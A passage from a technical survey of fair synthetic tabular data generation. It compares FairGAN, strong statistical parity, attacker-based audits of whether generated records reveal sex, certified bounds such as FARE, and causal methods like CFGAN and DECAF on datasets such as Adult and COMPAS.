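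| Bank Marketing | Age | 0.126 | 0.001 ± 0.011 | 0.060 ± 0.056 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.258 | 0.009 ± 0.102 | 0.208 ± 0.072 |
| Law School | Race | 0.302 | 0.024 ± 0.036 | 0.153 ± 0.072 |

In every dataset, the classifier's gap on real people is several times larger than the gap in the generated labels. The generated gaps are also averages of signed values, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. For COMPAS, the mean is 0.009 but the standard deviation is 0.102, so individual tables were often well away from parity, in both directions.

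COMPAS is a scoring system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and the label here is whether its score was low or high. To explain why the gap barely fell, Rajabi and Garibay looked for proxies and found that the column RecSupervisionLevel had a correlation of 0.757 with the score. They conclude that proxies were still producing disparate impact. They report the column's correlation with the label, not with race, but a column so closely correlated with the score will probably reproduce most of the score's racial gap. Its name suggests a recommended level of supervision, which may have been based on the score. If so, the tree could recover a real defendant's original score from this column, regardless of the average labels in the generated table.

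Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models*, reproduced some of these results and varied the size of TabFairGAN's penalty. At most points on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, the synthetic table had a low parity gap, but a classifier trained on it had a high one when tested on real data.

Only two exceptions were found to the pattern of fair records leading to unfair decisions, and neither is of much use. When the penalty is small, it barely constrains the generator, so the records are unfair as well as the decisions. When it is large, the generator collapses and gives nearly everyone the most frequent label. A classifier trained on those records treats both groups alike because it makes the same prediction for everyone.

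### Parity at every threshold

Predictions can remain unequal when labels are equal on average, even if the features keep their real distribution. Suppose someone relabels a random 22% or so of the low-earning women in Adult as high earners, which gives women the same share of favourable labels as men. A woman whose features gave her a probability p of a high income now has a probability p + 0.22(1 − p) of a high-income label. A classifier that predicts a high income when this probability exceeds ½ changes its prediction only for women with p between about 0.36 and 0.5, so most women get the same decision as before.

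Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023), in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, call data of this sort "naively fair". Working at MOSTLY AI, a company that sells a synthetic data generator, they proposed to equalise the whole distribution of label probabilities instead of its average. If Z is a classifier's score and t the threshold for acceptance, strong statistical parity requires

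$$P(Z\ge t\mid S=1)=P(Z\ge t\mid S=0)\quad\text{for every }t.$$

The method adjusts a table after an ordinary generator has produced it.

1. Train a classifier on the synthetic table and compute each artificial person's probability of the favourable label.
2. Compare the men's and women's probabilities at 100 evenly spaced quantiles, and fit a function f that maps the women's values onto the men's.
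3. Replace each woman's probability P with λf(P) + (1 − λ)P, where λ sets the strength of the correction from 0 to 1.
4. Draw new labels for the women from the adjusted probabilities.

With full correction, a woman ranked in the top fifth of women gets roughly the same probability as a man ranked in the top fifth of men. Any threshold then accepts about the same share of each group. One can change λ, or choose another label or sensitive attribute, without retraining the generator.

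Krchova and colleagues tested the method on Adult and on the 2001 Dutch census, where the label is whether a person has a prestigious occupation. In the census data, almost 63% of men and 33% of women do. They generated each synthetic dataset ten times and tested four kinds of classifier on held-out real records. The table gives the absolute gap, averaged over 101 thresholds, for the best-performing classifier on each dataset, which was a form of gradient boosting in both cases.

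| Training data | Adult gap | Adult AUC | Dutch census gap | Dutch census AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.198 | 0.929 | 0.288 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0 | 0.198 | 0.920 | 0.291 | 0.911 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.911 | 0.140 | 0.901 |
| Synthetic, λ = 1 | 0.013 | 0.889 | 0.019 | 0.864 |

Averaging over all thresholds can make a method look fairer than it is, because at extreme thresholds a classifier accepts nearly everyone or nearly no one. But at λ = 1, the standard deviation on Adult was only 0.008 across runs and thresholds combined, so large gaps must have been rare at any threshold.

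According to Krchova and colleagues, fairness carries over to real people under two conditions. The generator must preserve the distribution of the real data, and the later classifier must predict the label about as well as the generator does. The first condition keeps the two distances in the inequality above close to zero, but it is incompatible with FairGAN's aim, because features that match the real ones reveal sex as well as those do.

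The method has another drawback, which the gap and the AUC do not measure. A man and a woman with identical features now have different probabilities of the favourable label, and a classifier can learn this only by using sex or its proxies. In slides by Krchova and colleagues, the corrected table still contains the sensitive column. In the FairGAN paper's terms, using that column to make decisions is disparate treatment, which Xu and colleagues ruled out by removing sex before training their classifiers. A classifier that uses sex or its proxies can still use education and working hours because it can offset their relation to sex, which probably explains how the AUC can stay near 0.89 with almost no gap.

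The correction also covers only one label at a time. If someone else uses the table to predict occupation instead of income, the adjusted income labels don't make those predictions fairer. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025) observes that most fair generators target a single task chosen in advance. Part of the appeal of independence was that one table would be fair for every task, but *Synthetic Data* says that a single fair dataset for a whole organisation still needs research.

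### A definition based on the user's incentives

Abroshan and colleagues start from the fact that no dataset can prevent an unfair classifier, since a user can always ignore the data and accept only men. A publisher can at most arrange matters so that a user who wants accuracy also ends up with fairness. They therefore define fair generation as a constrained optimisation. With P for the real distribution, P′ for the generated one and d for any measure of distance, the publisher solves

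$$\min_{P'}\;d(P,P')\quad\text{subject to the labels of }P'\text{ meeting the chosen fairness criterion.}$$

For statistical parity the constraint is simply that the data gap is zero. FairGAN asks for more, and Abroshan and colleagues use the chain rule of mutual information to separate the extra part:

$$I(X,Y;S)=I(Y;S)+I(X;S\mid Y).$$

Parity concerns I(Y;S), the label's dependence on S. The remaining term, I(X;S∣Y), measures how far the features still differ between men and women with the same label. They see no natural reason to remove this difference, and some of the information it contains may be useful. They also criticise *DECAF*'s definition, which judges fairness on real data but does not require the synthetic table to resemble that data.

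Three propositions connect their definition to decisions about real people. If the generated labels have a gap of at most δ and a classifier is wrong about a share ε of the generated records, its gap on those records is at most

$$\delta+\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{P'(S=0)}+\frac{1}{P'(S=1)}\right).$$

The other two propositions bound how much the classifier's error and its gap can grow when it moves to real data, in terms of the total variation distance between P and P′.

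These bounds are too loose to guarantee fair decisions on Adult. With its proportions of men and women, the bracket is about 4.5, so an error rate of 15% allows a gap of 0.68 even when the labels have perfect parity. The bound for the move to real data adds about 54 times the distance between P and P′, so it is informative only when that distance is below 0.018. Giving women the same share of favourable labels as men is alone enough to create a distance of about 0.065. Abroshan and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate classifier may not exist for some data, and leave the analysis of the best achievable classifier to future work.

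Their experiments give better support than the bounds. They built a generator with a penalty on the label's dependence on sex and fitted logistic regressions to its tables. As they increased the penalty, the average gap on real records from Adult fell from 0.182 to about 0.025, while the AUC fell only from 0.848 to 0.827. They also measured how much the average prediction changed when they switched only a person's recorded sex. The change was 0.076 without the penalty, 0.021 with a weak one, and 0.217 at the strongest setting in their main comparison. The classifiers probably began to use sex directly to offset the proxies, as strong statistical parity also seems to require. A lender that may not use sex in its decisions could not use those classifiers.

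Tests on held-out records also cover only people like those in the dataset. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* cautions that such a test measures fairness on the original test distribution, not the fairness of later decisions about real individuals. *Beyond Privacy* adds that publishers can keep a classifier fair in later use only if they know where others will use it, which they do not always know. A bank that trains a classifier on a synthetic version of Adult would have to measure the gap again on its own applicants, whose occupations, working hours and family circumstances may relate to sex differently than they did in the 1994 survey.

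## How to test whether generated records hide the sensitive attribute

By the end of FairGAN's training, the attribute discriminator, D₂, may output values close to 0.5 for every generated record. This shows only that one network, with its final weights, could not distinguish records of men from records of women. The generator had been trained against that particular network for many updates, and D₂ had to learn from records that kept changing. A new classifier trained after the generator is finished has neither disadvantage. Researchers call such a classifier an attacker or a probe.

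D₂'s loss can also be misleading. In the earlier one-column example, a parity gap of 0.10 shifted V₂ by only 0.01, a change that is easy to miss in a fluctuating training curve.

### The best possible attacker and the largest possible gap

If an attacker answers "man" for a share π₁ of artificial men and π₀ of artificial women, its balanced error rate is again (1 − (π₁ − π₀))/2. The largest value that π₁ − π₀ can take is the total variation distance, TV, so for the best attacker

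$$\min_f \mathrm{BER}(f)=\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}}{2}.$$

*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) proves that this attacker assigns each record to the group in which it is more likely. The attacker is the optimal D₂ with its output rounded to a yes or no.

The distance also limits the gap of any classifier that sees only these records:

$$|\text{classifier gap}|\le \mathrm{TV}.$$

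Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) use both facts in *FARE* to derive fairness certificates. The bound cannot be tighter, because a lender that approved everyone whom the best attacker classifies as a man would have a gap equal to the distance. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) proves a converse: for every classifier, there is a representation with only two values whose distance is no larger than the classifier's gap. The classifier's decisions, published alone, are one such representation.

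Suppose a generated table has only two columns, sex and whether the person works long hours, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women work long hours. The total variation distance between the men's and women's records, leaving out the sex column, is then 0.6. No attacker who guesses sex from working hours can get a balanced error rate below 0.2, and no classifier that uses only working hours can have a gap above 0.6 between its rates of positive predictions for men and women.

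In practice, an attacker gives only a lower bound on the distance. If its balanced error rate is b, the distance is at least 1 − 2b, but a failed attack gives no upper bound, because a better attacker might succeed. Estimating the distance by counting rows doesn't work either when the table has many detailed columns. Almost every row is then unique, so the generated men and women would share almost no rows, and the estimate would be near 1 even for a generator that ignores S.

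### What FairGAN's error rate implies

The FairGAN paper adopts ε-fairness, which concerns every possible classifier, but tests it with only a linear support vector machine. The classifier's balanced error rate when predicting the sensitive attribute rose from 0.1538 on the real data to 0.3862 on FairGAN's tables. Xu and colleagues conclude that little disparate impact remains.

The second figure implies that the distance between the generated records for men and those for women is at least 1 − 2 × 0.3862, or 0.228. At least one classifier therefore has a larger gap on FairGAN's records than the 0.1989 gap in the original income labels.

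Comparing 0.228 with 0.1989 is slightly unfair to FairGAN, because 0.1989 is for one particular label and 0.228 is for the task that exploits sex most. On the real data, the same attacker gives a distance of at least 0.692. FairGAN therefore removed about two thirds of what a linear attacker can find, a substantial reduction, but the generated records are still far from independent of sex. When its successor, FairGAN+, aimed at equalized odds, the error rate was 0.321, which implies a distance of at least 0.358.

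Chance variation cannot explain the remainder. The standard deviation across FairGAN's five tables was 0.0036, which gives a conventional 95% interval of about 0.382 to 0.391 for the mean error rate, or 0.22 to 0.24 for the implied gap. That interval applies to linear attackers that see only the features. The best attacker of any kind does at least as well, and so does the best attacker that also receives the label, since it can ignore the label.

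The generator may have left these traces even though D₂ detected them. D₂ had two hidden layers and could represent anything a linear classifier can, and at λ = 1 the objective allows some dependence in exchange for realism. Comparing D₂'s final error rate on fresh records with that of new attackers would show whether D₂ missed the traces. If both detect the same traces, the remedy is a larger λ. If only the new attackers detect them, FairGAN needs a stronger or better-trained D₂.

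### Attacks after adversarial removal

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that a fresh attacker can recover a sensitive attribute even when the training adversary does no better than chance. They trained networks to predict, for instance, the sentiment of Twitter messages, while an adversary was trained to predict the author's race, gender or age from the network's internal representation. Each group made up half of the data, so chance was 50%. In the experiment on race and sentiment, the adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%. A new attacker with the same architecture reached 56.0% when trained and tested on the same messages, and 59.7% on messages not used in the adversarial training.

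In the other three experiments, attackers reached accuracies between 57.3% and 63.1%. With equal groups, 63.1% corresponds to a parity gap of 0.26. Adversarial training did remove some information about the sensitive attribute, since attackers had reached 64.5% on race and sentiment without it.

Strengthening the adversary helped only partly. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. Making the adversary wider helped in some experiments but not in others. Overfitting did not explain the attackers' success, because they also recovered the attributes from the adversary's own training data. Elazar and Goldberg found that the messages attackers consistently got right contained rarer words, which may have received too few updates during training. Rare categories in a table, such as an uncommon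 country of birth, closely resemble these rare words.

Balunović and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Adult dataset with three adversarial methods for learning representations. They compared the kind of attackers used in training with attackers that were larger or preprocessed their input.

| Method | Attackers of the training kind | Stronger attackers | Accuracy on income |
|---|---|---|---|
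| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.68% | 74.50% | 85.99% |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.00% | 85.18% | 85.90% |
| LAFTR | 72.05% | 84.58% | 86.09% |

The comparison doesn't include a chance level, which would be 50% if both groups count equally, as they do in the paper's theory, and about 67% if every row of Adult counts equally. The stronger attackers beat both figures. In the most striking case, MaxEnt-ARL, the method's own adversary scored exactly 50% while another attacker scored about 85%, roughly equal to a linear classifier's balanced accuracy on the unprotected data. LAFTR's training adversary had one hidden layer of 8 units, and the attacker that beat it had three layers of 200 units.

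Like FairGAN, GANSan outputs table rows. The error rates that Aïvodji and colleagues measured on Adult imply gaps of only 0.04 to 0.06. At one setting on German Credit, however, the error rates imply a gap of at least 0.10 for gradient boosting and at least 0.36 for a support vector machine, so an auditor who used only gradient boosting would have missed most of the leak.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, set limits on the parity gap and trained several methods 20 times each on Adult and two other tabular datasets. Most of the established methods, including LAFTR, exceeded those limits more often when the downstream task was to predict S than when it was an ordinary prediction task. Even methods that met the limit on validation data often exceeded it on test data.

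*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result for tables. Its model learns from many artificial tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. An adversary discourages the model's internal representation from encoding whichever column the user marks as sensitive. On census data from Alabama, a new gradient-boosting attacker predicted the sensitive column with an AUC of 0.783 from the raw features, 0.746 from the representation of a similar model that had no adversary, and 0.542 from the representation of the model with the strongest adversary, where chance is 0.5. For an attribute with two values, an AUC of 0.542 implies a distance of at least 0.043.

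This is close to hiding the attribute, but Kenfack and colleagues used only one kind of attacker. The figure is also an average over gender, race and age, so one of them could be more exposed than the others. Across its settings, the model was 2% to 11% less accurate than the strongest model without a fairness term.

Even a simple classifier can sometimes recover an attribute that an adversary was meant to hide. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) predicted the age of mice from tables of gene activity, using an adversary to remove information about unwanted attributes of the samples. The adversary's predictions grew steadily less accurate, yet a newly trained logistic regression still recovered a considerable part of that information. A stronger adversary usually reduced the leak, though not at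 every step. Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary may be too limited, which a better one would fix, or that the attribute may correlate with what the model has to predict, in which case a better adversary would not help.

Experiments on images show that the test result depends on the kind of attacker. *FairSplit* (2026) separates an image representation into a fair part and a sensitive part. On the fair part, a linear attacker reached a balanced accuracy of 50% to 64%, where chance is 50%, but a non-linear attacker recovered the attribute in every setting. *FairNVT* (2026) reports that attackers with three or ten hidden layers recovered more than its basic attacker did.

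However, *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (2022) found that adversarial training reduced attack success to about 50% on every dataset it tested. Those attackers saw only a classifier's output probabilities, so the training had far less information to remove than it would from a whole record. A FairGAN user receives whole records, so the failures of adversarial training are more relevant here, even though most of them concern internal representations rather than generated rows.

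### Bounds that cover every attacker

A few methods restrict the form of the data so that the best attacker's success can be calculated, or at least bounded, without searching for attackers.

Fair Normalizing Flows uses separate encoders for men and women. Each is a normalizing flow, an invertible network whose exact output densities can be computed. Balunović and colleagues use these densities to apply the best attacker's rule directly, and use a sample to estimate the distance between the two groups' encoded distributions. On Adult, they obtained a limit of 61.12% on any attacker's accuracy, and the attacker they trained reached 59.56%. Income predictions were 84.43% accurate, compared with about 86% for the adversarial methods. The limit still allows a parity gap of up to 0.22, about the same as the gap that one linear attacker demonstrated in FairGAN's tables.

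This guarantee holds for the estimated distribution of the real records that enter the encoders. If each group's estimate is within ε/2 of the true distribution in total variation distance, the true distance exceeds the calculated one by at most ε. But Balunović and colleagues acknowledge that ε is often impossible to calculate, and they rely on trained attackers to check that the limit holds in practice.

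The method does not work for FairGAN, because a generative adversarial network cannot compute the probability of a given record. It would work for a generator that can, such as a normalizing flow or an autoregressive model, which produces a row one column at a time. Such a model specifies the distribution of its generated records exactly, so the guarantee would no longer depend on a density estimate, and the only remaining error would come from sampling. By the formula in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, about 87,400 records per group would determine the distance to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

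FARE restricts the data more severely. A decision tree sorts people into a limited number of cells, and everyone in a cell receives the same representation. An attacker can then use nothing except the cell, and with k cells the distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|P(\text{cell }i\mid S=1)-P(\text{cell }i\mid S=0)\big|.$$

Suppose three cells hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the men and 30%, 30% and 40% of the women. The distance is 0.2, and no classifier that sees only the cells can have a larger gap. Since the true shares are unknown, Jovanović and colleagues put confidence intervals around the counts from a finite sample and combine them into a limit that holds with 95% confidence. They assume only that the records are independent draws from the population in question, so the limit doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the kind of classifier.

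In one example from a health dataset, a classifier had a measured gap of 26.2%, and FARE's certified limit was 39.1%. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below the limit. The representation loses some detail, and even at its most accurate, FARE was up to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than a classifier using the original features. Luo and colleagues found FARE's limits loose, often several times larger than the gap they wanted to guarantee.

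A publisher could pass generated rows through such a tree, certify the resulting cells, and tighten the limit by generating more rows. The certificate would not cover the original, detailed rows. If every distinct row counted as its own cell, most cells would contain one record and the limit would be uninformative. The tree doesn't need S as an input, so it can also sort real applicants, but a certificate for them requires a sample of real people.

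Luo and colleagues' method lets the user choose the largest acceptable gap and the probability of exceeding it. It trains an attacker on one part of the data, computes a confidence limit for the attacker's gap on another part, and returns no representation if the limit is too high. In the experiments, it met its target at a permitted failure rate of 10%. However, the proof assumes the best possible attacker, but the method trains an ordinary network to approximate it. An audit of records generated by a network like FairGAN's would also have to rely on such an approximation.

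### An audit in six steps

1. Decide which columns the attackers will receive and how large a gap is tolerable, before seeing any results.
2. Freeze the generator and draw a large new table with equal numbers of artificial men and women. Divide it into parts for training attackers, for choosing between them and for the final test.
3. Train several kinds of attacker from random starting weights: a linear classifier, gradient-boosted trees, a kernel support vector machine, and neural networks larger than D₂.
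4. Train the same attackers on real records, and on generated records with the S column shuffled.
5. Choose the attacker with the lowest balanced error rate on the second part and apply it once to the third. Report its error rate beside the chance level of 0.5, with the implied gap and a confidence interval.
6. Retrain the generator with other random seeds, repeat the audit, and report the worst result as well as the average.

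Step 1 needs a tolerance because FairGAN's objective leaves some dependence at any finite λ, and a good attacker will detect it given enough records. The test should therefore check whether the gap exceeds a small value, such as 0.02. The attackers should receive both X and Y if the publisher claims that whole records hide S, and X alone if the concern is a classifier that will use only the features.

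Generated data has an advantage in step 2 because a generator can easily produce 100,000 test records per group, while auditors of real data often have no more than 500. For an attacker that answers "man" about half the time, the 95% margin on the gap is roughly ±0.062 with 500 records per group and ±0.004 with 100,000.

Step 3 uses several kinds of classifier because a representation can look fairer when tested with one kind than with another, as Jovanović and colleagues illustrate. The controls in step 4 catch errors in the audit. An attacker that can't predict sex from Adult's real features is too weak to be informative, and one that predicts a shuffled column better than chance suggests a leak between training and test records.

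Step 5 keeps a separate part of the data for the final test because the lowest of several noisy error rates usually underestimates the true error. Because the balanced error rate is an average, a value of 0.47 could mean either that every record leans slightly toward one sex, or that 6% of the records reveal sex with certainty and the rest not at all. Listing the records about which the attacker is most confident distinguishes these cases and may turn up rare categories that the adversary missed.

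Testing several training seeds is necessary because adversarial training gives erratic results. Balunović and colleagues built a small example where a representation can hide the group completely and still predict the label perfectly, but adversarial training rarely hid the group completely in 100 runs with different seeds. FairGAN's data gap also varied about seven times as much across five tables as random sampling would explain for tables of that size, so most of the variation must have come from training.

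Five successful runs are also weak evidence about a method. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate could still be up to 45%, and even after 20 successes in 20 runs it could be up to 14%. A publisher who releases records from a single generator mainly needs an audit of that generator. If the publisher retrains until a generator passes, the repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely, which is why Luo and colleagues refuse to test a second candidate after a failure. Testing on fresh samples reduces the role of luck, but repeated selection still favours a generator that happens to evade the particular attackers used. The publisher should therefore test the final candidate against some kinds of attacker that played no part in the selection.

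Passing the test shows only that the generated records hide the sensitive attribute. A table with random values in the sex column would pass easily, but classifiers trained on such tables were still unfair to real people.

A larger sample does not remove the main uncertainty either. More records narrow the interval around the chosen attacker's gap and help attackers learn weaker patterns, but the total variation distance can still exceed the interval's upper end. In the earlier example, a degree and long hours reveal sex only in combination. As the table grows, the weights of a logistic regression on these two columns approach zero, and its predicted probabilities approach 0.5 for everyone. An attacker that uses the combination identifies every person's sex. An auditor who knows about this pattern can add such an attacker, but when a generator produces dozens of columns, S can remain detectable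 in combinations that nobody thought to test.

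## Removing only some of the dependence with causal models

When a generated table is fully independent of S, the generated records of men and women have the same distribution in every other column. In a hospital's table, pregnancy and prostate cancer would be equally common in both sexes. A student or diagnostic model using such a table would learn something false, with no benefit to patients.

The same problem affects anyone who uses a generated table to describe real people. An economist who measured the income gap between men and women in FairGAN's versions of Adult would find an average of about 4 percentage points, when the real gap is 20. This error is especially serious in a study of discrimination, because the method has removed most of the evidence the study is looking for.

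Some differences between groups may also have a legitimate explanation. *DECAF* gives the example of college admissions, where women can appear to be at a disadvantage only because they apply to more competitive courses. Suppose one course accepts 50% of its male and female applicants alike, and another accepts 20% of each. If 80% of men apply to the first course and 80% of women to the second, the college accepts 44% of men and 26% of women. With these applicants and acceptance rates, it could reach statistical parity only by favouring women within a course.

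Causal methods try to remove only the unfair part of such a difference. Someone draws a graph of which columns influence which, decides which paths from S to Y are unfair, and removes those. Which paths are unfair cannot be determined from the data. In *Supplementary Material for "DECAF"*, van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021) compare two cases. In one, education affects a person's résumé, which affects whether they get a job. In the other, race affects where a person lives, and the postcode affects whether they get a loan. Both graphs have the same structure, a chain of three columns, but van Breugel and colleagues regard the first case as fair and the second as redlining.

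### Three notions of fairness on a small graph

Suppose that sex influences occupation, working hours and income, and that occupation and hours also influence income. There are then three paths from sex to income: the direct arrow, one path through occupation and one through hours. Say that 60% of men and 30% of women have a well-paid occupation, that 50% of men and 20% of women work long hours, and that the two are unrelated within each sex. Let M, O and H equal 1 for a man, a well-paid occupation and long hours, and 0 otherwise. The probability of a high income is

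$$P(Y=1)=0.05+0.10\,M+0.30\,O+0.20\,H.$$

This gives 43% of men and 18% of women a high income. The direct arrow accounts for 0.10 of the 0.25 gap, the path through occupation for 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, and the path through hours for 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06.

*DECAF* translates three notions of fairness into sets of arrows to cut. Fairness through unawareness forbids only the direct use of S. Statistical parity forbids any dependence of the prediction on S. Conditional fairness lies between them and requires the prediction to be independent of S among people who share the same values of the admissible columns, which someone has accepted as legitimate grounds for the prediction.

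| Notion | Arrows cut | Remaining gap in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 |
| Fairness through unawareness | Sex → income | 0.15 |
| Conditional fairness, with occupation admissible | Sex → income, hours → income | 0.09 |
| Statistical parity | Sex → income, hours → income, occupation → income | 0 |

Conditional fairness would cut the same arrow as unawareness if both occupation and hours were admissible, and the same arrows as parity if neither were. If sex and income both influenced another column, such as car ownership, unawareness would also require cutting one of the two arrows into that column, because a classifier that saw the column could use sex to interpret it.

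Every cut in the table removes an arrow that ends at income. Sex still influences occupation and hours, so the generated features keep their real distribution, and sex can be predicted from them as well as from real features. This is the opposite of FairGAN's approach. It means that a classifier trained on the generated data can also be fair to real people, because the proxies no longer help it predict the label. In this graph, however, parity removes every influence on income, so the label is random and no classifier can predict it.

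A smaller gap in the labels doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a classifier predicts a high income when the probability exceeds ½. Both before and after the first cut, it does so only for people with both a well-paid occupation and long hours, who make up 30% of men and 6% of women. After the cuts for conditional fairness, in a table that is two-thirds men, nobody's probability reaches ½, so the gap is zero because the classifier predicts a high income for nobody.

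### CFGAN's two generators

Xu and colleagues followed FairGAN with CFGAN, which they present in *Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks*. Like FairGAN, it has two discriminators, but it also has two generators. Each generator has one small network per column, and these networks are connected the way the columns are in the graph. In the example above, the network for income would receive the generated sex, occupation and hours, plus some random numbers of its own.

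The first generator imitates the observed world. The second simulates a world in which someone has intervened to set everybody's sex to the same value, written do(S = 1) or do(S = 0), and everything else follows from that. The generators share their weights and random numbers, and differ only in how S gets its value. The total effect of S on Y is

$$P(Y=1\mid do(S=1))-P(Y=1\mid do(S=0)).$$

In the small graph, nothing influences sex, so the total effect equals the parity gap of 0.25. The two differ when a column influences both S and Y, because intervening on S removes that column's influence on S.

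One discriminator compares the first generator's records with real ones, as in an ordinary adversarial network. The other receives only the label from the second generator and predicts whether S was 1 or 0. A weight λ balances the two adversarial losses. Because the generators share weights, training the second to give both sexes the same labels also changes the first, whose records the publisher releases. Unlike CFGAN's, FairGAN's attribute discriminator receives the whole row, so it also penalises differences in occupation and hours.

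To remove the effect of S along only one path, the second generator passes the changed value of S along that path alone. For the path through occupation, the occupation network receives "man" while the income network receives "woman", and the discriminator compares the result with a record generated with "woman" throughout. CFGAN can also be trained for counterfactual fairness, which concerns people with a given profile. It keeps only the random numbers that produced that profile in the first generator and reuses them in the second with each value of sex.

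The experiments used the Adult dataset with every column reduced to two values, and counted any effect between −0.05 and 0.05 as fair. CausalGAN, an earlier network, has the same causal structure but no fairness term. The χ² distance measures how far each table is from the real one.

| Training data | Total effect | Effect through marital status | χ² distance | Accuracy, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
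| Real data | 0.194 | 0.175 | 0 | 81.8% |
| CausalGAN | 0.172 | 0.151 | 14,482 | 81.4% |
| FairGAN | 0.002 | 0.013 | 41,931 | 80.9% |
| CFGAN, for total effect | 0.010 | not reported | 14,566 | 81.3% |
| CFGAN, for marital status | not reported | 0.003 | 19,724 | 80.4% |

CFGAN removed the total effect and produced a table almost as realistic as CausalGAN's, while FairGAN's table was nearly three times as far from the real one. Xu and colleagues suggest that FairGAN removes too much information because it does not account for causes. FairGAN also has a broader aim, since it is designed to hide sex in every column. The accuracies differ by less than 1.5 percentage points, and one version of CFGAN did worse than FairGAN.

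The generator can reach a total effect of zero without weakening any path. In the small graph, it could leave occupation and hours unchanged and give women a direct advantage of 0.15, which cancels the effect of the other two paths. A classifier trained without the sex column would then still favour people with well-paid occupations and long hours, most of whom are men. The experiments measured effects in the generated tables but not the parity gap on real people, so they don't show whether this happened.

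### DECAF's cuts after training

DECAF avoids such offsetting because it is trained without a fairness objective. It also has a small generator for each column, whose inputs include only the columns that influence that column, and a single discriminator that scores how realistic the records are. Once this network imitates the real data, the publisher cuts arrows while generating the table. To cut the arrow from sex to income, DECAF gives the income generator a surrogate value of sex, drawn at random from the whole population, while the row keeps its own value. A row labeled female may therefore contain an income generated as if the person were male. The same trained network can produce tables for different notions of fairness or for different labels.

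If the causal graph is correct, the guarantee holds for the best possible predictor trained on the table generated after edges are removed from the graph. It does not cover equalized odds, which depends on the classifier's errors.

On Adult, van Breugel and colleagues took the causal graph from earlier research and treated education, occupation, work class and weekly hours as admissible. They trained a neural network on each generated table and tested it on real records, with ten repetitions. The results table also gives the average change in the prediction when only a person's recorded sex is switched.

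| Version | Columns whose arrows into income are cut | AUC | Change when sex is switched | Classifier gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | None | 0.807 | 0.116 | 0.180 |
| DECAF, no cuts | None | 0.781 | 0.152 | 0.198 |
| Unawareness | Sex | 0.765 | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| Conditional fairness | Sex, marital status, relationship | 0.769 | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| Statistical parity | Those three and the four admissible columns | 0.672 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

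Full parity lowered the AUC by about 0.11, while conditional fairness lowered it by only about 0.01. Under parity, income could depend only on age, race and native country, so a table that is fair to women could still reproduce racial discrimination.

Cutting only the arrow from sex to income, as unawareness requires, removed nearly three quarters of the gap on Adult, which suggests that most of the gap is direct. The CFGAN experiments, however, found no direct discrimination in Adult and traced nearly all of the total effect to paths through marital status. Deleting the sex column before training DECAF gave a gap of 0.044 and an AUC of 0.769, no worse than cutting the arrow. Van Breugel and colleagues argue that deletion is inferior because the generator then attributes the direct effect of S to its proxies, but these figures don't show that disadvantage.

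A second experiment tested whether DECAF could undo discrimination that had been added to a small dataset of credit applications by randomly denying credit to one ethnic group. If it can, accuracy on the original labels should improve. The AUC rose from 0.713 without cuts to 0.875 with the cuts for parity, while the gap fell from 0.511 to 0.011. This directly answers the objection that a fair table misdescribes the world, but it depends on knowing exactly which arrow carries the discrimination. The comparison with FairGAN is unclear, because the main paper reports that FairGAN removed the added bias about as well as DECAF did, but the supplement lists a gap of 0.510 for FairGAN.

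### Errors in the graph and the replication

If the graph is wrong, DECAF may leave an unfair path in place. If the person who draws the small graph omits the arrow from sex to hours, the rule for statistical parity does not cut the arrow from hours to income, and a gap of 0.06 remains in the labels. Algorithms can estimate a graph from data, but several graphs often fit the same data equally well. For its three notions of fairness, DECAF needs only the graph's independence statements to be correct, so a reversed arrow may do no harm. Direction matters for CFGAN because an intervention changes only what comes after S. The CFGAN paper also assumes that the data are sufficient to calculate the causal effects, which can fail if something unrecorded influences two of the columns.

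van Breugel and colleagues tested DECAF with faulty graphs by randomly removing, adding or reversing arrows in the credit graph. Removing arrows made the generated data less realistic, but they report that DECAF still removed the bias in every case. This is weaker reassurance than it appears. They chose the added arrows so that none created a new indirect path from ethnicity to the decision, and in this graph parity required only two cuts, one for the added direct arrow and one for an indirect path. On Adult, it required seven, which leaves far more room for a mistake.

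Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to repeat both DECAF experiments in *[Re] Replication Study of DECAF*. The published code was incomplete, so they had to rewrite or add large parts of it. They reproduced most of the data quality results for Adult. The fairness measures generally followed the original pattern, but the numbers were not comparable in either absolute or relative terms, so the exact gaps in the Adult table deserve little trust. They could not reproduce the credit experiment, though they had changed its set-up considerably. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* cites Wang and colleagues as criticising DECAF for reducing unfairness poorly, which is harsher than their own conclusion that methods like DECAF have great potential.

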